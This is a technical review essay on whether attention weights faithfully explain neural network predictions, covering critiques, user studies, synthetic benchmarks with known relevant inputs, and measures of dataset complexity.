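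Even a clean intervention doesn't necessarily reveal what a component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) compares the problem to one in studies of zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts their singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The sudden loss also disturbs other regions, so it doesn't isolate the function of the silenced one. Similarly, when researchers silence attention heads, later components compensate by an amount that varies between inputs, so the measured effect includes their response. This complicates causal claims about deep models, but not about the single-step classifier, where only a fixed output layer follows the attention step.

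Grimsley and colleagues' narrower conclusion is that attention weights *alone* can't causally explain a prediction. This is more convincing, because a weight's effect depends on the hidden state it multiplies. They recommended non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones. A classic example is the graph of Königsberg's bridges, which explains why no walk can cross each bridge exactly once. The argument that a long text leaves many weights free to vary is an explanation of this kind, but it doesn't show why the network classified a particular review as negative.

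### Matching the method to the purpose

Bastings and Filippova asked what people want from attention-based explanations. In many of the papers they cited, the goal was to find out which input words mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a developer. Developers need explanations to be faithful to the model more than they need them to be plausible, because a model may not work the way people expect.

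For this goal and user, Bastings and Filippova saw no reason to use attention. Methods designed to measure the relevance of inputs usually account for the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point in it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, starts with the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the words. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Even in machine translation, where researchers first displayed attention weights, Ding and colleagues (2019) had obtained better word alignments from relevance methods than from attention.

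The argument is strong for LSTM classifiers, where gradient-based rankings generally did better in erasure tests. It is weaker for transformers, where post-hoc methods often disagree and a developer still has to choose one. Bastings and Filippova did not endorse a particular method and acknowledged that some are unreliable. They also doubted that scores for individual words could fully explain a deep network's prediction.

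Bibal and colleagues replied that networks learn attention anyway, so it would be useful if it could also explain their predictions without additional tools. They added that the debate has prompted researchers to develop more faithful forms of attention. Neither reply shows that ordinary attention weights identify the important inputs.

A better reply is that attention weights show how the model routes information between positions, which a single gradient score per word does not. Bibal and colleagues describe research that used attention to find heads in BERT that link verbs to their direct objects, or nouns to their determiners. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention "retrieval heads", which copy information directly from the prompt.

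Bastings and Filippova agreed that the role of attention is worth studying, but findings about it mostly describe a model's general behaviour. A developer who knows where an attention head gets its information still doesn't know whether that information changed a particular prediction.

Attention can help with that question too, if researchers first use removal experiments to learn which heads to rely on, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with AT2. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model that writes out its reasoning about images. For each pairing of an image region with a passage of generated text, the method averages each head's attention separately, so a model with 32 layers of 36 heads yields 1,152 numbers. The method uses these numbers to predict the effect of removing the region. Estimating the result of a removal experiment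 from attention takes less computation than running one, which suits Bastings and Filippova's goal but weakens their case for ignoring attention.

### Trust and understanding

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations help people judge an image classifier called VGG-16. They recruited 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none with a background in computer vision or deep learning, and randomly divided them into nine groups. All the groups saw pictures of birds with the network's predictions, and eight also saw explanations:

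- Five groups saw heatmaps from CAM (class activation mapping), Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.
- Three groups saw other kinds of explanation. One kind rated the importance of concepts such as stripes, another identified features whose presence or absence supported the classification, and the third showed how the image would have to change to get a different classification.

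The participants then judged which images the network would classify correctly. Akula and Zhu defined justified positive trust as the share of correctly classified images that a participant expected the network to get right, and justified negative trust as the share of misclassified images that the participant expected it to get wrong. Their measure of reliance combines the two.

The heatmap groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations on any of these measures. The groups that saw concepts or changes to the image did significantly better than the heatmap groups, but the paper doesn't report by how much. Participants also rated the explanations they saw from 0 to 9, and the table gives the range of group averages.

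| Rating | Heatmaps | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 1.5 to 2.1 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Sufficiency | 1.1 to 2.4 | 6.0 to 8.1 |
| Appropriate detail | 1.5 to 3.4 | 6.5 to 6.9 |
| Confidence | 2.8 to 4.8 | 4.1 to 5.3 |
| Understandability | 3.1 to 4.5 | 5.3 to 5.5 |
| Accuracy | 2.9 to 4.1 | 4.9 to 5.2 |

The groups did not differ significantly on the last three ratings. In another test, participants compared the reliability of three networks of different quality, and heatmaps again helped them no more than no explanation did.

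The paper's title is broader than its evidence. VGG-16 has no attention layer, and Akula and Zhu used "attention" to mean heatmaps from post-hoc methods. Their results are evidence against presenting explanations as heatmaps, including heatmaps from LRP and gradients, which Bastings and Filippova discussed as alternatives to attention. The results don't show how people respond to softmax weights.

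An explanation can also increase people's understanding of a system while reducing their trust in it, or do the reverse. Wiegreffe and Pinter imagined an AI system that bases its predictions on the anger of the god of thunder. A faithful explanation would sound absurd and should lower people's trust in the system, but it would improve their understanding and help the designer correct the error. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment with the opposite result, in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models on gender-biased data and penalized attention to words such as pronouns. The models still relied on these words, but the attention maps no longer showed this, which led users to believe that the models were unbiased.

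Akula and Zhu's measures don't reward blind trust, since a participant who always expects the network to be right scores zero on negative trust. But predicting success and failure is only part of understanding. Someone could learn that VGG-16 fails on blurred photographs without knowing which features it uses to identify a bird. Researchers could test that knowledge by asking participants how the classification would change if the bird had a different beak.

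*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond to real attention weights. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type, such as randomized trial or systematic review. They saw the prediction and predicted probability from XLNet, a pretrained transformer that was very accurate at this task. In every condition except plain text, they also saw words highlighted according to the last layer's attention weights, averaged over all heads.

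The experts' average rating for the helpfulness of the highlighted words was at most about 3 out of 5, while their averages for the predicted probability were above 4. For systematic reviews, they gave shading behind the words an average of 2.58 and bars below the words only 1.75, even though people can compare bars more precisely. The study was small, and last-layer averages are a crude summary of a transformer's attention. Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the highlighting seemed to the experts, not whether it helped them understand XLNet's predictions.

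## Testing attention on datasets where the relevant inputs are known

Attention is easier to evaluate when researchers know which inputs determine the label, which they can ensure by building the dataset themselves. In several such tests, attention identified the relevant inputs far more often than expected by chance. However, some networks attended to the wrong inputs while classifying almost perfectly, so their accuracy was little or no help in detecting the problem.

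### What a built dataset leaves open

Nobody knows in advance which inputs a network will use when it is trained on ordinary data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls ground-truth explanations ill-defined for such data, because the network may have learned shortcuts people would not think of. For example, a bird classifier may use the background as well as the bird. The paper's dataset places circles, squares and triangles on busy illustrations, so the background should not help the network identify the shape.

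The designers of such a dataset know which inputs determine the label, but a network may predict the label from other inputs. For example, Adebayo and colleagues built a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background always matched the animal, and assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on these pictures could be accurate using the animal alone, the background alone or both. A heatmap that highlighted the animal might therefore have been right.

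To make other ways of predicting the label useless, they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a new feature that matches the new label. Without the planted feature, a two-class network's expected accuracy cannot exceed $\max(r, 1-r)$. If $r = 0.5$, the limit is 50 per cent, so a network that reaches 97 per cent must be using the planted feature.

A network may use a feature's absence to make a prediction. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the network can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both places as relevant in every image.

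Another approach is to measure importance on the trained network itself. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes how researchers do this with FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, by altering individual parts of a bird and recording how the prediction changes. This is an erasure test with the advantage that the dataset's makers can control what the altered picture looks like.

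### Bags labelled by presence, AND and XOR

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, studied bags, which are unordered collections of items with one label for the whole collection. Medical data often have this form. For example, a tissue slide may be labelled cancerous although only a few patches show cancer. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) had applied attention to such problems and displayed the weights for bags of handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a 9.

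Haab and colleagues used the same kind of network, a classifier with one attention step. It processes each item separately, so the mixing that makes LSTM heatmaps hard to read cannot occur.

Every item belongs to population 0, 1 or 2, and population 0 never affects the label. There were three rules:

- **Presence:** the bag is positive if it contains population 1. Population 2 does not occur.
- **AND:** the bag is positive if it contains both populations 1 and 2.
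- **XOR:** the bag is positive if it contains one of the two but not the other.

The AND rule resembles a tumour in which two communities of cells help each other grow, while the XOR rule resembles one in which they weaken each other.

The researchers applied each rule to three types of data. Each Gaussian item is a list of four numbers drawn from one of three overlapping normal distributions, with means of (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1) for populations 0, 1 and 2. In the digit data, images of 3 and 9 are populations 1 and 2, and all other digits are irrelevant. Each item in the single-cell data is a set of 27 protein measurements for a cell from a breast tumour, and two types of basal cell are the relevant populations. All bags held 250 items.

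Haab and colleagues treated the attention weight as a score for recognising relevant items, and measured its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) in positive bags. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant item has a larger weight than a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For example, if two relevant items have weights of 0.40 and 0.25, and two irrelevant ones have 0.30 and 0.05, the relevant item has the larger weight in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. The AUC doesn't require a cut-off between large and small weights.

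To imitate a developer who doesn't know which items are relevant, the researchers chose the five network settings with the best validation accuracy for each task. They trained 100 networks with each setting, using different random seeds. They called a setting bad if at least 10 per cent of its networks had an attention AUC below 0.65. The last column gives Spearman's correlation coefficient between a network's validation accuracy and its attention AUC.

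| Data | Rule | Average attention AUC | Bad settings out of 5 | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Presence | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 5 | 0.65 |
| Digits | Presence | 0.80 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 2 | −0.01 |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Single cells | Presence | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| Single cells | AND | 0.75 | 3 | 0.07 |
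| Single cells | XOR | 0.77 | 3 | 0.04 |

Attention was better than chance on average in all nine tasks. It was less dependable when the label involved two populations, with 10 of 15 settings bad for each of AND and XOR, compared with 2 of 15 for presence. On average, however, attention did as well on XOR as on presence, and it did worst on AND for all three types of data, even though under XOR one population on its own can carry no information about the label. Haab and colleagues do not explain this ordering.

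The Gaussian scores are low partly because the populations overlap, so even an ideal score could reach only about 0.92 under the presence rule. But overlap can't explain the 0.59 under the AND rule, since adding up the last three numbers of each item would give about 0.89.

### Accurate networks with wrong attention

Every network reached 100 per cent validation accuracy on two of the tasks, presence in Gaussian data and presence in single-cell data, so accuracy could not distinguish good attention from bad. (The table gives the correlations for these tasks as 0.) Accuracy was a moderately useful guide to attention quality only for the Gaussian AND and XOR tasks.

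Attention AUC can still vary widely when only the most accurate networks are kept. Haab and colleagues took the top tenth of networks in each setting by validation accuracy and measured the gap between the best and worst attention AUC. Across tasks, the gap ranged from 0.28 to 0.83 in each task's least stable setting and from 0.06 to 0.27 in its most stable.

The networks with poor attention gave nearly the same weight to most items. A small minority got more, but these were not necessarily relevant. The design of the bags makes this solution easy to learn. Under the presence rule, about half the items in a positive bag are relevant. In the Gaussian data, each of the four numbers therefore averages close to 0.5 across a positive bag and close to 0 across a negative one, with a random error of about 0.07. Uniform attention is enough to tell the bags apart, so a network gains little in training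 by giving relevant items more weight.

Haab and colleagues found similar results with other proportions and bag sizes, except in extreme cases, so this abundance of evidence may not be the only cause.

Attention weights can accurately reflect the averaging step even when their AUC is low. A network with nearly uniform attention averages nearly everything, and the differences between relevant and irrelevant items are in the hidden states. The danger is that a biologist will take the few highlighted cells for the cause of the diagnosis. Haab and colleagues worried about this because a researcher could spend money on experiments testing a hypothesis from a meaningless heatmap.

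### Averaging the attention of several networks

Since most networks had reasonable attention, Haab and colleagues proposed training 20 networks and averaging their attention weights for each bag. The networks can share one setting and differ only in their random seeds, or they can come from several good settings. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the attention AUC was 0.65 or lower.

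| Task | One network | 20 networks, one setting | 20 networks, several settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, presence | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Gaussian, AND | 69.3 | 32.0 | 15.3 |
| Gaussian, XOR | 42.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, presence | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, AND | 12.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Digits, XOR | 11.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Single cells, presence | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single cells, AND | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single cells, XOR | 10.7 | 0 | 0 |

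Averaging works well here partly because a poor network with nearly uniform attention adds about the same amount to every item, so it hardly changes the ranking that the good networks produce. The middle column shows the mean over five settings, which hides the fact that averaging failed badly in some of them. Mixing settings avoided these failures.

Failures remained on the AND tasks with Gaussian and digit data. Haab and colleagues suspected that the networks focused on different items, and suggested taking a majority vote instead of an average.

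An averaged heatmap is useful for learning about the data, such as which cells distinguish dangerous tumours. It is less useful for checking one network's prediction, because it shows what 20 networks tend to attend to, and the network in use may be one of the bad ones. Averaging also requires training 20 networks instead of one.

*CAR-MIL* (2026) instead changes how a single network is trained, adding counterfactual reasoning about its attention. On bags of digits that supported or refuted the bag's label, the network's attention matched the known evidence substantially better than ordinary attention did, and it still classified the bags well.

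### Labels that depend on one segment

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) studies inputs in which a single segment determines the label, unlike the bags above, where many items carried the same evidence.

They began with real photographs and a captioning network like the one in *Show, Attend and Tell*. Whenever the network wrote a word such as "dog", they compared its attention with the box that annotators had drawn around the dog. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.54, against 0.24 for 20 image patches chosen at random out of 196. This comparison overstates how well attention locates the object, because spread-out weights overlap with a large box wherever they peak. Even uniform attention would have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a box that covers a quarter of the image. It is fairer to compare the random patches with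 the 20 patches that received the most attention, which scored 0.43.

For a cleaner test, Pandey and colleagues built mosaics of nine segments. One segment is foreground, and its class is the mosaic's label. The other eight are background, and the training data do not mark which segment is which. A focus network scores the segments to produce attention weights, and a classification network receives the weighted average. The researchers measured how often the foreground segment had the highest score, which would happen in 11 per cent of mosaics by chance.

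They found three ways a network can predict accurately while focusing on the wrong inputs, and illustrated each with points in a plane and 200 training mosaics.

**The focus network can treat one class as background.** Suppose the classes are cars, planes and birds, and the focus network scores cars and planes above the background but birds below it. In a mosaic with a bird, attention falls on background segments, and the classification network learns to label input that looks like background as "bird". In the experiment, such a network classified every mosaic correctly but focused correctly in only about 67 per cent of them, which corresponds to two of the three classes. A linear focus network could have chosen the correct segment every time, but training didn't produce one.

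**The focus network is too simple.** In the second example, no straight line separated foreground from background, so a linear focus network could not focus correctly for every class. The classification network compensated for the focus network's errors. Accuracy was again 100 per cent and correct focus about 67 per cent.

**The classification network is too powerful.** In the third example, the classification network could use the plain average of the nine segments to tell six classes apart. It learned this before the focus network had learned anything useful, and for three of the classes the focus network ended up giving more weight to the background. Something very similar seems to have happened in Haab and colleagues' bags.

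In the first two cases, an erasure test might approve of the misleading heatmap, as with the combinatorial shortcuts that Bai and colleagues described.

Pandey and colleagues next looked for changes that would improve the focus. One was to average hidden states from the focus network instead of the raw segments. Others replaced or modified the softmax:

- an entropy penalty, which rewards concentrated weights during training
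- sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero
- spherical softmax, which squares the scores before dividing by their sum, $a_i = s_i^2 / \sum_k s_k^2$
- hard attention, which passes on only the segment with the highest weight when predicting

They tested these on mosaics of points and on mosaics of small photographs, which had three foreground and seven background categories. Each table cell shows the accuracy followed by the rate of correct focus, both in per cent.

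| Attention | Photographs, raw segments | Photographs, hidden states | Points, raw segments | Points, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0, 79.8 | 95.1, 86.2 | 98.9, 77.8 | 99.7, 87.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8, 80.0 | 95.4, 83.6 | 99.1, 77.3 | 99.9, 87.9 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8, 91.4 | 94.2, 85.5 | 98.6, 77.1 | 99.8, 87.2 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2, 91.1 | 95.1, 91.3 | 96.2, 71.8 | 99.8, 89.1 |
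| Hard attention | 92.1, 87.6 | 74.5, 86.5 | 97.3, 12.1 | 84.9, 10.6 |

With an ordinary softmax, about a fifth of the heatmaps highlighted the wrong segment. Averaging hidden states improved the softmax results on both datasets. Sparsemax raised correct focus by almost 12 points on raw photographs but made little difference in the other three comparisons, so its benefit depends on the data and the network. Meister and colleagues had found no benefit from sparse attention in text classifiers, where the encoder had already mixed information from different words.

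The hard attention results for points are doubtful. A network that sees only the chosen segment, and chooses the right one 12 per cent of the time, has to guess among three classes the rest of the time. Its accuracy should be below 50 per cent, but the reported accuracy is 97 per cent.

In preliminary experiments, Pandey and colleagues also noticed that accurate networks that focused on the wrong inputs usually had spread-out attention weights. Haab and colleagues' poor networks did too, so nearly uniform attention may be a useful warning sign. But the results with the entropy penalty show that forcing the weights to concentrate on fewer inputs does not correct the focus.

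### Planted words in beer reviews

Text classifiers complicate such tests because their hidden states mix information from different words. Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews positive or negative. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones, so that only the articles could reveal the label. They tested an LSTM like Wiegreffe and Pinter's on these reviews.

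The network's accuracy was over 97 per cent, so it must have used the relevant words. Those words received 8.6 per cent of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9 per cent share of all words.

In two further datasets, the articles matched the label in only one half of each review. In the other half, the articles were randomly either all "a" or all "the". Zhou and colleagues trained 11 networks on each dataset, and all were over 97 per cent accurate. The table gives the average percentage of attention, followed in brackets by the percentage of words.

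| Where articles match the label | Matching articles | Other articles | All other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3 (7.9) | None | 89.7 (92.1) |
| First half | 15.9 (4.1) | 5.9 (3.8) | 78.2 (92.1) |
| Second half | 12.0 (3.8) | 12.6 (4.1) | 75.4 (92.1) |

The matching articles received a disproportionate share of the attention, but most of it still went to words unrelated to the label. When the second half mattered, the useless articles received as much attention as the useful ones. The networks also differed greatly, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points across the 11. One network trained on reviews with matching articles in the first half attended only to those articles.

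This is strong evidence against reading an LSTM's attention weights as measures of word importance, because label reassignment rules out the possibility that the network relied on other words instead. The hidden states that received high attention may still have been useful, since the LSTM may have carried the articles' information to other positions. Zhou and colleagues did not test for this, but another of their results is consistent with it. They trained rationale models, which first select some words and then pass only those to the classifier. On the first dataset, these models selected the articles almost perfectly, with one exception.

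### Synthetic time series

In *Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions*, Barić, Fumić and colleagues (2021) generated several series of numbers at once from known equations and had networks predict the next values from the last ten. The equations provide the ground truth because they specify which series and earlier time steps each new value depends on.

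In one of the ten datasets, for example, each series depends only on its own past:

$$x_t = \tfrac{1}{2} x_{t-3} + \tfrac{1}{2} x_{t-7} + \text{noise}.$$

Attention should then select the series itself and the values three and seven steps back. In another dataset, two series generate each other, so attention should select the other series. The table shows which series three of the four networks selected.

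| Network | Each series depends on its own past | Two series generate each other |
|---|---|---|
| seq2graph | Almost uniform | Biased towards the first series |
| TCDF | Correct, but often found no dependence | One series generates both |
| IMV-LSTM | Correct and clear | Correct but less clear |

The fourth network, DA-RNN, has no attention weight for a series' own past values, so neither dataset suits it. Its attention weights were almost uniform on data in which the first series generated all the others.

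Good predictions did not guarantee correct attention here either. Seq2graph's attention was wrong for the two series that generate each other, but its mean squared error on them was 0.00032, not far from IMV-LSTM's 0.00024. For the independent series, seq2graph's average weights were all between 0.18 and 0.22, close to the 0.2 that uniform attention over five series would give.

IMV-LSTM, unlike the others, keeps a separate part of its hidden state for each series, which is probably why its weights could be matched to the series. Its weights on time steps were still unreliable. They were biased towards the end of the window, while seq2graph's were biased towards the beginning. Barić and colleagues suspected that the recurrent layers caused these biases. IMV-LSTM also failed when the first series acted as a switch that determined which series generated two of the others, because its attention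 attributed those two to their own past.

The most surprising result came from the logistic map, an equation that produces either very regular or chaotic behaviour. Two series followed versions of

$$x_t = r\, x_{t-k}(1 - x_{t-k}),$$

with $k = 3$ for one and $k = 5$ for the other, and a third series was the average of the two expressions' past values. At $r = 1.5$, IMV-LSTM's attention was completely wrong. At 3.55, where the values oscillate, it was much closer, and at 3.56996, where they become chaotic, it was correct for the first two series but still wrong for the third.

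Barić and colleagues concluded that a network doesn't need to learn the true dependence if the task is too easy. At $r = 1.5$, all the series settle at one third, so the network can predict correctly by copying any of them. Its attention then doesn't match the equation, but may still correctly describe how the network made its prediction. The same thing happened in a simulated magnet, a 10-by-10 grid of spins that each interact with four neighbours. IMV-LSTM picked out the neighbours clearly at high temperature, but less clearly at low temperature, where the spins seldom change.

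The evidence is less exact than Haab and colleagues' because Barić and colleagues judged the attention by looking at heatmaps, without a score, and trained IMV-LSTM only three times on most datasets.

### Logical rules with every combination of inputs

If a dataset contains every possible combination of inputs and a network classifies them all correctly, its outputs must match the rule that determines the labels, whatever it computes internally. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, built such datasets from logical gates. AND, OR and XOR gates each receive a few inputs of their own, and another gate combines their results into the label. The remaining inputs don't affect the label.

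For each combination, the researchers listed the smallest sets of inputs that determine the label. If an AND gate is true, all its inputs are needed, but if it is false, one false input is enough. An OR gate needs all its inputs when it is false and only one true input when it is true. An XOR gate, which they define as true when exactly one input is true, needs all its inputs when it is true. When it is false, two true inputs are enough, unless all the inputs are false, in which case all are needed.

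Attention weights have no natural cut-off below which an input counts as unimportant. Schwenke and Atzmueller therefore used the irrelevant inputs to set one, requiring the needed inputs to score higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input.

The 2024 paper tested 12 explanation methods, including attention rollout but not raw attention weights. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) added raw attention weights and extended the tests to 21 datasets. The following results for attention come from two-layer transformers that made no errors on the test data.

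Attention scored at least one needed input too low in 35 per cent of combinations, or 48 per cent when both labels counted equally. A random ranking would do worse. With two needed and two irrelevant inputs, for example, it would fail five times out of six. But attention's failure rate is still high for a network that makes no mistakes on such a small task.

The weights contained more information than these rankings suggest. Schwenke and Atzmueller averaged the attention between each pair of input values over the dataset, separately for each label, and used the averages as a simple classifier. It agreed with the network's output in 76 per cent of cases. With one score per input, agreement fell to 60 per cent. Whether an input matters to an XOR gate depends on the other inputs, and a single score can't express that. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspected that taking the maximum of each row to reduce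 the table to one score per input had partly caused the poor rankings.

Among the 13 other methods, integrated gradients ranked needed inputs best, failing in 25 per cent of combinations, or 26 per cent with the labels counted equally. Rollout failed in 29 per cent, or 35 per cent with the labels counted equally. No method consistently captured all the needed inputs in any type of dataset, and all had trouble with XOR. The comparison with attention is only approximate, because many of the other methods, including integrated gradients, were also tested on convolutional networks.

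Attention had the best average rank of all 14 methods on datasets that combined AND, OR and XOR gates, but only a middling rank on datasets with AND and OR gates. Because these ranks combine several criteria and compare the methods with each other, they don't show that attention became more accurate as the rules became more complicated.

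## How the complexity of a dataset can be measured

Attention weights identified the relevant inputs more reliably under some labelling rules than others, and results for positive diabetes cases differed from those for film reviews in most of the experiments on real text. Dataset complexity could explain these differences, but researchers use the term for several properties that don't always increase together. For example, two classes may overlap heavily even when only one input matters, or be perfectly separable even when no single input is informative on its own.

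### Datasets, models and explanations

Dataset complexity concerns the relation between inputs and labels, whereas model complexity concerns the network, such as its number of parameters. One can vary while the other stays fixed. For example, Bae and Jeong (2026), in *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, used the same 2,461-parameter network design to distinguish different pairs of handwritten digits, some of which look much more alike than others.

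Explanation complexity is a third property, which depends on how many inputs an explanation treats as important. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, divide the absolute value of each input's score by the total and calculate the entropy of the resulting shares $p_i$:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy ranges from 0, when only one input is important, to $\ln n$, when $n$ inputs are equally important. Attention weights are already shares, so the formula applies to them directly. The weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.80, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three inputs. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations for models that combine several kinds of input, describes using entropy this way for individual attention heads.

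A simple dataset can produce a complex explanation. Some of Haab and colleagues' networks spread their attention almost evenly over 250 items, although the label depended only on whether one population was present. The number of inputs also matters, because the maximum entropy grows with it. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between explanation complexity and the number of features in a dataset. If the paper measured complexity by entropy, some of that correlation is due to the higher maximum.

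Some studies of explanations describe datasets by simpler properties. *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* (Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues, 2021) grouped 41 tabular datasets by 15 such properties, including the number of features, the number of examples and the balance between classes. These properties are easy to calculate but give little information about the rule that connects inputs to labels.

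### Overlap between classes

Ho (2003), in *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*, traced the difficulty of classification to three sources:

- **Ambiguous classes.** In many fonts, the lower-case letter "l" and the numeral "1" have the same shape, so no classifier can tell them apart by shape alone.
- **A complicated boundary.** Two classes may alternate like the squares of a checkerboard.
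- **Too few examples for the number of features.** A classifier then has to guess in the regions without examples.

In theory, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the labels would measure the complexity of the boundary between classes, but no algorithm can calculate this length in general. Ho and Basu (2002) therefore used simple geometric measures. *How Complex is your classification problem?* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) surveys research on such measures and collects 22 measures in a software package.

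One of the simplest is Fisher's discriminant ratio. For a single numerical feature and two classes, it is

$$f = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the feature's means in the two classes, and $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are its variances. Suppose that negative reviews contain four negative words on average and positive reviews contain one, with variances of 2 and 1. The ratio is then $(4 - 1)^2/(2 + 1) = 3$. Ho takes the largest ratio among all the features, because one good feature is enough to make a problem easy. Lorena and colleagues use a similar ratio $r$ but report $1/(1 + \max r)$, so that harder datasets get higher values.

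The ratio is quick to calculate, but it only detects differences between means. If one class forms a ring around the other, their means can be identical although the classes never overlap. The ratio can also make a dataset look difficult when the boundary is diagonal and separating the classes requires combining two features. In an XOR dataset with two bits, each bit has the same mean in both classes, so the ratio is zero, as it would be for random labels in a large dataset.

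Other measures of overlap use the range of each feature's values. One of them divides the length of the interval that the two classes share by the feature's full range, then multiplies these ratios across all features. The product shrinks as features are added, so 100 features that each overlap by 90 per cent give only 0.00003, which wrongly indicates an easy problem. A single unusual example can also change the result by stretching a range.

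All these measures need a fixed list of numerical features. To apply them to text, a researcher must first convert each text into such a list, perhaps of word counts or averaged embeddings, and the measured complexity depends on the conversion.

### Neighbours with different labels

Nearest-neighbour error can handle curved boundaries. It predicts each example's label from the closest other example and records how often the prediction is wrong:

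$$N3 = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[y_{N_1(i)} \neq y_i\big].$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, $N_1(i)$ is its nearest neighbour, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The measure requires the distance between every pair of examples, so doubling the dataset roughly quadruples the computation. Mislabelled examples raise the measure's value, which also depends on how the researcher defines distance.

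The nearest-neighbour error also depends on how densely the examples cover the possible inputs. If an XOR dataset contains each of the four combinations of two bits once, the error is 100 per cent, because every example's nearest neighbours have the opposite label. Including each combination twice reduces the error to zero, because every example then has an identical neighbour with the same label, even though the rule is unchanged. Ho calls the complexity measured from a given set of examples *apparent* complexity, and warns that a sparse sample can make a hard problem look easy or an easy one look hard.

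A related measure uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the examples. The measure is the share of examples that are linked to an example of the other class. This share can be high even when a straight line separates the classes, if the gap between them is narrower than the usual distance between examples of the same class.

Bae and Jeong extended the nearest-neighbour idea to larger neighbourhoods. For the $k$ nearest neighbours of each example, they calculated the average share with a different label:

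$$C_k = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[y_i \neq y_{N_j(i)}\big].$$

When $k = 1$, this is the nearest-neighbour error. They then averaged over neighbourhoods of different sizes and divided by $q$, the probability that two examples drawn at random have different labels:

$$C_{\text{MS}} = \frac{1}{k_{\max}\, q} \sum_{k=1}^{k_{\max}} C_k.$$

The largest neighbourhood, $k_{\max}$, is the square root of $n - 1$, rounded down. For their datasets of 512 examples, it is 22.

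Dividing by $q$ makes datasets with different class sizes easier to compare. If 90 per cent of examples belong to one class, two random examples have different labels only about 18 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for two equal classes. The first dataset would therefore look simpler without the division, even if its labels were random. Dividing by $q$ gives random labels an average value of 1 in both cases.

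Among the digit pairs that Bae and Jeong selected, the measure ranged from about 0.013 for 0 and 1 to 0.277 for 4 and 9. Since the classes were equal in size, a value of 0.277 means that about 14 per cent of an image's neighbours showed the other digit. In another experiment, they labelled digits as odd or even and randomly flipped some of the labels. The measure rose as they flipped more.

This last result also points to a limitation, because the measure cannot distinguish noisy labels from an exact but intricate rule, or show how many inputs determine the label. An XOR dataset with 128 copies of each input combination would have a value of 0, since all 22 nearest neighbours of every example would be identical to it.

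### Correlated and redundant inputs

Principal component analysis offers a simple measure of correlation between features. It replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by how much of the data's variance each one captures. Lorena and colleagues define

$$T4 = \frac{m'}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of original features and $m'$ is the number of combinations needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance. If a dataset has ten features and five are copies of the other five, $T4$ is at most 0.5. Lorena and colleagues treat higher values as a sign of greater complexity, so on this measure correlated features make a dataset simpler. The calculation needs no labels, which is convenient but means that it can't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones. It also detects only linear relationships.

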